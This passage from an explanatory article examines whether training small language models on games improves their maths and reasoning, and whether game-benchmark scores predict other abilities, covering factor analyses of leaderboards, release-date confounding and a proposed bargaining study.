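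This resembles the studies of music lessons with active control groups, but the comparison is demanding for the games because the non-game group practised on material much like the tests, 43% of it competition mathematics. The game group had no such material, yet scored higher on mathematics, 45.7 to 40.6 on Qwen3-4B-Base, and slightly lower on logic and spatial puzzles. This is a good result for a developer who wants cheap training material, because nobody has to write questions or check answers, but it doesn't show that games teach something other reasoning practice can't.

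Two details make the lead of the game-trained copies less certain. Li and colleagues trained one copy for each model and condition, so they cannot tell how much of a 1.7-point gap is due to chance. They also report the same total length for 8,208 game records as for about 40,000 non-game solutions, which would make the average game record about five times as long. All copies trained for about the same number of steps, on 32 records at a time. If those counts are right, the game-trained copies processed roughly five times as much text, which alone might explain a small lead.

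### Reasoning and moves

Another comparison group imitated the same games without the teacher's reasoning, seeing only the positions and moves. This made every model much worse. Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 45.5 to 28.8 and Qwen3-8B-Base from 53.5 to 13.3. The models had learned to answer immediately, and the three larger ones often wrote their answers to test questions as game moves.

So the benefit came from the written reasoning that accompanied the moves, which a much larger model had supplied. Trinchero and Sala's chess lessons likewise helped only the pupils who also learned problem-solving rules. The common-elements theory fits here too. Li and colleagues think the synthesised games helped with mathematics more than the SPIRAL games did because many of the synthesised games score hands and holdings by arithmetic, such as sums, bonuses and remainders.

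The variety of games mattered more than the number of recorded games. With that number held constant, the average score rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. With all 29 families, the average score rose quickly up to about 1,000 recorded games and then stayed flat.

### What further self-play added

The second stage uses no teacher, so the objection that the model is only copying a better reasoner does not apply. This stage raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 62.5 to 64.9, but it raised Mistral-Nemo's by only 0.9 points and GLM-4-9B's by 0.3.

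Even these gains depended on how the expected result of a game was estimated. With hundreds of variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so SPIRAL's running average for each role is unreliable. Li and colleagues combined the average of the other recent plays of the same variant from the same seat with a prediction from the variant's rules and size, based on all the games so far. In the main experiments each variant came up five times in a batch, so the two estimates had equal weight. If the other four plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the model would learn from the difference between its result and 0.3. With SPIRAL's method on the same games, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 0.2 points instead of 2.4, and Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B got slightly worse.

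The three SPIRAL games also became less useful for training as the models improved. Draws rose from 7–13% of games at the start to 25–31% at the end, and a draw gives a weaker signal about which play was good. On the synthesised games, draws stayed at 15% or below.

The second stage has no active control group, because Li and colleagues compared self-play only with other self-play. They could have given the copy that had practised non-game reasoning further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Without such a control, the results don't show whether the extra 2.4 points required games.

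Li and colleagues also tested how well their models played. After both stages of game training, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base won 42.5% of its series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 54 variants that were new to it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is the same size and had its developer's ordinary training, but none of the game training.

### Weak and negative results

These studies contain more disappointing results than their summaries suggest. Imitation training on the three SPIRAL games lowered Mistral-Nemo's average from 43.1 to 42.7. Its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 32.2% to 16.9%, and to 20.1% with the synthesised games. Guessing would give about 25% on these four-option questions, so the trained model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Non-game reasoning practice lowered the score much less, to 29.7%.

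Qwen3-4B's score on the science test when working alone also fell after MARSHAL's training, from 39.4% to 34.9%. In GameSmith too, knowledge scores rose less than logic scores, as one would expect, because the games contain no facts about chemistry. Where knowledge scores rose, the model was probably making better use of facts it had already learned.

Liu and colleagues observed that gains levelled off after extended training and suggest that longer runs of the same kind would bring diminishing returns.

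### Strategy is still untested

All four experiments measured far transfer with questions that have one correct answer. Most of the tests covered mathematics, and the rest covered science, general knowledge, logic, tracking objects and programming. The experiments also tested the models on other games, such as Connect Four and larger versions of poker and Hanabi, but much of that is near transfer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that academic tests capture only part of what they would like to measure.

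Of the four studies, MARSHAL comes closest to testing broad strategic ability, because its models had to work with or argue against other models. But they were answering mathematics and knowledge questions, and the other models had no hidden interests. None of the studies had its models bargain with people over a price, bid in a realistic auction or manage a business against competitors.

The negotiation games may even teach a bad habit. In GameSmith's trading games, the player whose holdings gain more value wins. A trade that adds 5 to your holdings and 8 to your opponent's therefore puts you behind, though in ordinary business you should probably accept it because you end up better off. A model that learned this well would turn down deals that benefit both sides whenever the other side benefits more, so a higher score in the game would go with worse results in a real negotiation. Cooperative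 games such as Hanabi don't have this problem, but they leave out the conflict of interest that makes negotiation difficult.

The models in these four studies are also small, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 are almost certainly much larger and have had far more training in reasoning. SPIRAL's two already-trained models gained only 1 or 2 points, so the same games might do little for a leading model. But harder games could teach a large model deeper strategy that a small one may be unable to learn, so the effect could also be larger than these results suggest.

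### Why this does not contradict the research on people

Even if training on tic-tac-toe, poker and a trading game does raise a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on mathematics tests by 10 points, that would not cast doubt on the finding that chess lessons barely improve schoolwork, because the model and the pupils start with very different abilities.

A base model has been trained on a huge amount of mathematics but doesn't reliably use it. Practice that makes it reason step by step can help it use what it has already learned. A nine-year-old who learns chess has no comparable knowledge of algebra to draw on, and has already spent years learning how to take tests.

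Games and mathematics are also more alike as tasks for a language model than for a child. For a child, moving a knight has little in common with adding fractions on paper, but a model does both by reading a passage, writing out some reasoning and ending with a short answer. GameSmith even had the models mark their moves in the same way as their answers to mathematics problems. The common-elements theory therefore predicts more transfer in the model than in the child.

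Training also affects a model differently than lessons affect a child, who won't forget how to multiply after a term of badly taught chess. Each update can change all of the model's parameters, including those it uses for mathematics, so bad training on a game can ruin its mathematical ability within a few hundred steps.

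## How well game scores predict a model's other results

A leaderboard reader wants to know what a model's game score indicates about its other abilities, regardless of how the model acquired its skill. Researchers can study this by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, and checking whether the models that do well at games also do well on other tests.

Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of its benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. These figures suggest that nearly any test, including a game, is a fair guide to results on other tests, but they could have several causes, some of which would make a game score nearly useless for choosing between today's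 models.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Principal component analysis measures how much of a large table of scores a few numbers per model can reproduce. Suppose 50 models have each taken 30 benchmarks. The analysis weights the benchmarks so that the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. That total is the first component. The second component is another weighted total, which captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

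If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and the researcher first puts their scores on a common scale, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If 30 benchmarks are unrelated, the first principal component explains 1/30 of the variance in their standardized scores, or about 3%. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, it explains 52%, and if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, it explains 90%.

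Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounted for about half the variation, and all its weights were positive. A set of graduate-level science questions had the highest weight, 0.30. BALROG, in which models play several video games, had 0.27, a test of fixing real software had 0.23, and the hardest tier of a research mathematics test had 0.19. BALROG scores therefore correlate with general performance about as strongly as science or coding scores do.

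Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. That probably makes the scores look a little more one-dimensional than they are, because a model with an unusual weakness gets a typical score on any test it didn't take.

The Factorio Learning Environment, based on a video game about building automated factories, differs from BALROG. It is not among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on the first component, but it has a weight of 0.33 on the second. Tests of office tasks and of operating a computer also have positive weights on the second component, while tests of video understanding and advanced mathematics have negative ones. Anthropic's Claude models had the highest totals on this component and OpenAI's models the lowest, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. The second component is only borderline significant, but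 the contrast between BALROG and Factorio is still a reason not to treat games as one kind of evidence.

### One ability or many separate ones

Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each, but they improve them all at about the same time because customers want models that do many things.

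Scores on games and other benchmarks may be correlated because both depend on a general ability, or because developers invest in both. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but a game score would mean different things. Suppose a developer has never worked on bargaining, and its model does very well at unfamiliar board games. If a general ability explains the correlation, the model should bargain well too. If developers' investment explains it, there is little reason to expect the model to bargain well, and the correlation would last only as long as developers kept investing in both.

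Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence. It accepts that neither point is decisive, since specialised training might also improve other skills.

A better test would be a benchmark of an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If models' scores on it still followed the first component, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Even a secret game may resemble a familiar one. Epoch also suspects that people notice new benchmarks more when the best models do badly on them, which would make unusual skills look more separate than they are.

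Researchers could also track a skill that customers do not pay for across several generations of models to see whether it improves along with the others. Or they could train one skill and measure the rest, as in the experiments with small models. Those experiments gave mixed results, since game practice with written reasoning improved mathematics but practice on moves alone made it worse.

Psychologists use factor analysis, a method closely related to principal component analysis, to study human intelligence. The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote a rival way of evaluating AI, point out that factor analysis finds only abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model bargained equally badly, the analysis would not detect bargaining ability, however much it mattered to users. The method also can't find an ability that none of the tests requires, and most of the benchmarks in Epoch's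 analysis cover reasoning, mathematics and coding.

The team instead rates each question, before looking at any results, on how much it demands of 18 abilities, such as attention and comprehension. The researchers then use a model's record to build a profile of its abilities and forecast its success on new questions. They tested the forecasts on 15 older models, using types of task that the forecasts had not covered. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the forecast was higher for the one it got right between 73% and 85% of the time. Game Arena's developers could test their own ability profiles in the same way, by forecasting results outside the games.

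### Chess puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests only whether a model can find the best move in a position that appears in no other source. Epoch generated 100 positions by playing six random moves for each side and letting the chess program Stockfish finish the game at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch then used full-strength Stockfish to pick out positions with one best move that the weaker version had missed, and dropped those where the answer was an obvious capture. Models receive the position as a line of text and submit a single move.

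For comparison, five people each tried 20 of the puzzles, without help from a chess program.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| B | 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 |
| E | 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 |

Player B scored the same as a player rated 365 points higher and outscored one rated 230 points higher. Across the five, the correlation between rating and score is about 0.5, but with so few players the true figure is very uncertain. The individual scores are also imprecise. With only twenty puzzles, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the gap between B and C could well be luck. Player D accidentally saw an engine's answer to one puzzle, so Epoch left that puzzle out of D's score.

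When Epoch published the test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%, roughly the score of the weakest human player. That was almost a year ago, and models have improved a great deal since. Epoch released a second version in October 2026 after an outside audit. The audit found, among other things, that several Claude configurations often used up their text allowance before submitting a move. The new version prompts the model for an immediate answer when this happens. Epoch says chess has little broader significance but thinks the puzzles plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning.

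An informal clustering of Epoch's data in 2026 suggested that chess puzzles might measure something useful beyond chess. It compared each pair of benchmarks by the average gap between a model's standardised scores on the two, using only models that had taken both. A model 1.0 standard deviations above average at chess puzzles and 0.8 above average at coding would contribute a gap of 0.2. Three grouping methods all put chess puzzles together with tests of professional work, software repair, website building and multi-step office tasks. Competition mathematics fell into another group.

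The author guessed that chess and practical work both require thinking through the consequences of a series of actions. That is reasonable, but the author called the analysis a rough first pass and did not expect the groups to last. Many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, and the grouping methods disagreed about other benchmarks. The benchmarks also covered different sets of models, and a model that looks average compared with only recent models would look strong in a set that included many old ones. Two benchmarks can therefore be grouped together partly because the same generation of models took both.

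### Games compared with other tests

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares games with other tests more directly. A language model wrote simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the Steam video-game shop, and people played each version and asked for corrections. Seven models then played each game for two minutes of game time, with the action paused while they chose their moves. Every model averaged less than 10% of the median human score. The best was GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

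The seven models' ranking on these games correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation between the scores themselves was 0.81. With only seven models, a rough 95% interval for that correlation is 0.15 to 0.97. Ying and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They also report that the top six models did not differ significantly, so their order might have been different with another 100 games.

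Ying and colleagues also compared particular abilities. The models' ranking on games that need social reasoning correlated at 0.82 with a test of understanding other people's minds, and their ranking on planning games correlated at 0.82 with a block-stacking puzzle. These correlations don't show that planning games measure planning in particular, because if some models are simply better at everything, planning games would correlate just as well with the social test. Ying and colleagues report only the matching pairs. It would be much stronger evidence if planning games predicted planning better than they predicted social reasoning, but seven models are too few to establish that.

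*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on the narrower question of whether scores on visual puzzles predict how well models reason about real images. It gave 25 models 1,000 puzzles, such as working out which face of a cube ends up on top after a series of rolls, and 400 questions about photographs and videos, such as how a piece of furniture changes between assembly steps. The two sets required similar kinds of reasoning, and the correlation between models' scores on them was 0.935.

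Most of the models were small, with 2 to 35 billion parameters, and 16 of the 22 that anyone can download scored below 30% overall. Large differences between weak and strong models can produce a high correlation even if the test does not distinguish well between the best models. The table shows the four models with the highest overall scores. Each figure is an average over the four abilities in the test.

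| Model | Puzzles | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.8 | 58.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol led Gemini by 15 points on the puzzles but trailed it slightly on real images. Qwen3.8-27B came last of the four on the puzzles but beat Claude Opus 4.8 by nearly 8 points on real images. Among the top seven models, the correlation between the puzzle and real-image averages is about 0.7, so the puzzles still help in choosing between leading models, but less than one would expect from the headline figure.

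Liu and colleagues also showed four of the models one solved puzzle before each real question. This raised scores on questions about rules and constraints by 4.9 points on average, but lowered scores on fine visual detail by about the same amount. The overall average fell by 1.3 points. Models that did well on the puzzles also tended to do well on real images, but seeing an example puzzle did not reliably help. Similarly, chess skill in people correlates with other abilities that chess lessons barely improve.

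Neither study tests strategy outside games, and most of the GameStore games require little reasoning about other players.

### Newer models are better at nearly everything

Developers release models over several years, and later models usually do better on every test. This alone can make two unrelated abilities look closely linked. Here are four imaginary models:

| Model | Released | Game score | Office-work score |
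|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.95, but within each year the model with the higher game score has the lower office-work score. An employer who chose D over C for its game score would have picked the worse model for office work.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor on a large leaderboard appeared to be a proxy for model size.

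A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores move together among models released at the same time. If G is the game score, W the office-work score and D the release date, then

r(G,W given D) = (r(G,W) − r(G,D) × r(W,D)) / √((1 − r(G,D)²) × (1 − r(W,D)²))

Suppose game and office scores correlate at 0.80, game scores correlate with release date at 0.80, and office scores correlate with release date at 0.85. The top of the fraction is 0.80 − (0.80 × 0.85), or 0.12, and the bottom is about 0.32, so the partial correlation controlling for release date is 0.38. If game and office scores had correlated at 0.68, the partial correlation would have been zero, even though 0.68 looks high by itself.

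Whether to adjust for release date depends on the question. An employer choosing between two current models cares about the partial correlation. Someone forecasting whether models will negotiate better in two years may care about the whole trend, because later models really are more capable and the adjustment removes that progress.

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) adjusted for release date in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, which had scores for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. One model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations. None of the benchmarks is a game, but four imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted, the first factor's share fell to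 59.6%, though one factor still dominated. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Zhu then tested in two ways whether the four work benchmarks measure something that a general index misses. In the structural test, they did not form a factor of their own. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a version with three factors accounted for 81%, which reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The gain was small, but an interval for it excluded zero. It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data worse.

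The two tests gave opposite results largely because, with only 96 rows of data, a group of benchmarks has to stand out strongly to count as a separate factor, while even small differences can improve prediction. A game benchmark might therefore improve a forecast of some other ability without ever forming its own factor. But it would have to add information to a general average that already predicts work benchmarks well. Similarly, an employer who already has a candidate's reasoning score learns little from their chess rating.

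Krakauer (2026) also removed the time trend in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The correlations between benchmarks all stayed positive, but their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So release date explains part of the general factor in these data but not most of it.

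Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released from September 2024. The last figure comes from only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change. If the change were real, game scores would become a worse guide to other abilities over time, since a model could excel at games without being as good at other tasks. None of the benchmarks is a game, so we cannot tell from them whether that has happened.

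### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare language models' game scores with their results in strategic situations outside games, such as bargaining with people over a real price. Studies of general factors mostly don't include games, and studies of games compare game scores with results on test questions or images. Kelly's claim that Werewolf skills carry over to business is therefore untested.

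The missing study would need an outcome that depends on other people's choices. Researchers could have each model buy and sell goods for a client, bargaining with paid participants who keep whatever they gain. Each side would have a private price limit. The model's score would be the value it secured for its client, averaged over many participants and over its results as both buyer and seller. A model that never reached a deal would score badly, even if it bargained hard.

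The outcome would also have to be reliable, because noise weakens correlations. If two measures have reliabilities a and b (the share of variation in each that is not noise), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(a × b)

Suppose the true correlation between game skill and bargaining skill is 0.6, the game score has a reliability of 0.9, and 50 negotiations per model give a bargaining score with a reliability of 0.5. A study would then find a correlation of about 0.40. With 200 negotiations per model, the reliability of the bargaining score would rise to 0.8 and the observed correlation to about 0.51. For Game Arena's 39 models, that is 7,800 negotiations, far fewer than the matches the arena has already run, though paying people to take part would make each negotiation more expensive than a match.

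Researchers would then have to predict the bargaining results twice, first from release date and a general index, and then with the game scores added. If the game scores did not improve predictions for models that the researchers had held back, a buyer would learn nothing about bargaining from a game leaderboard beyond what a general index shows. Researchers should also test each game separately, because poker or the arena's own bargaining game might help where chess does not. They should fix the analysis in advance, since with ten games and several outcomes, some correlations could easily arise by chance.

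The main limit is the small number of models. After adjusting for date and a general index, 39 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.45, but the same chance of detecting one of 0.3 would require nearly 90. Many of the 39 are successive versions from the same company, so they provide less information than 39 independent systems would. Testing more models would therefore help only if they came from different developers.
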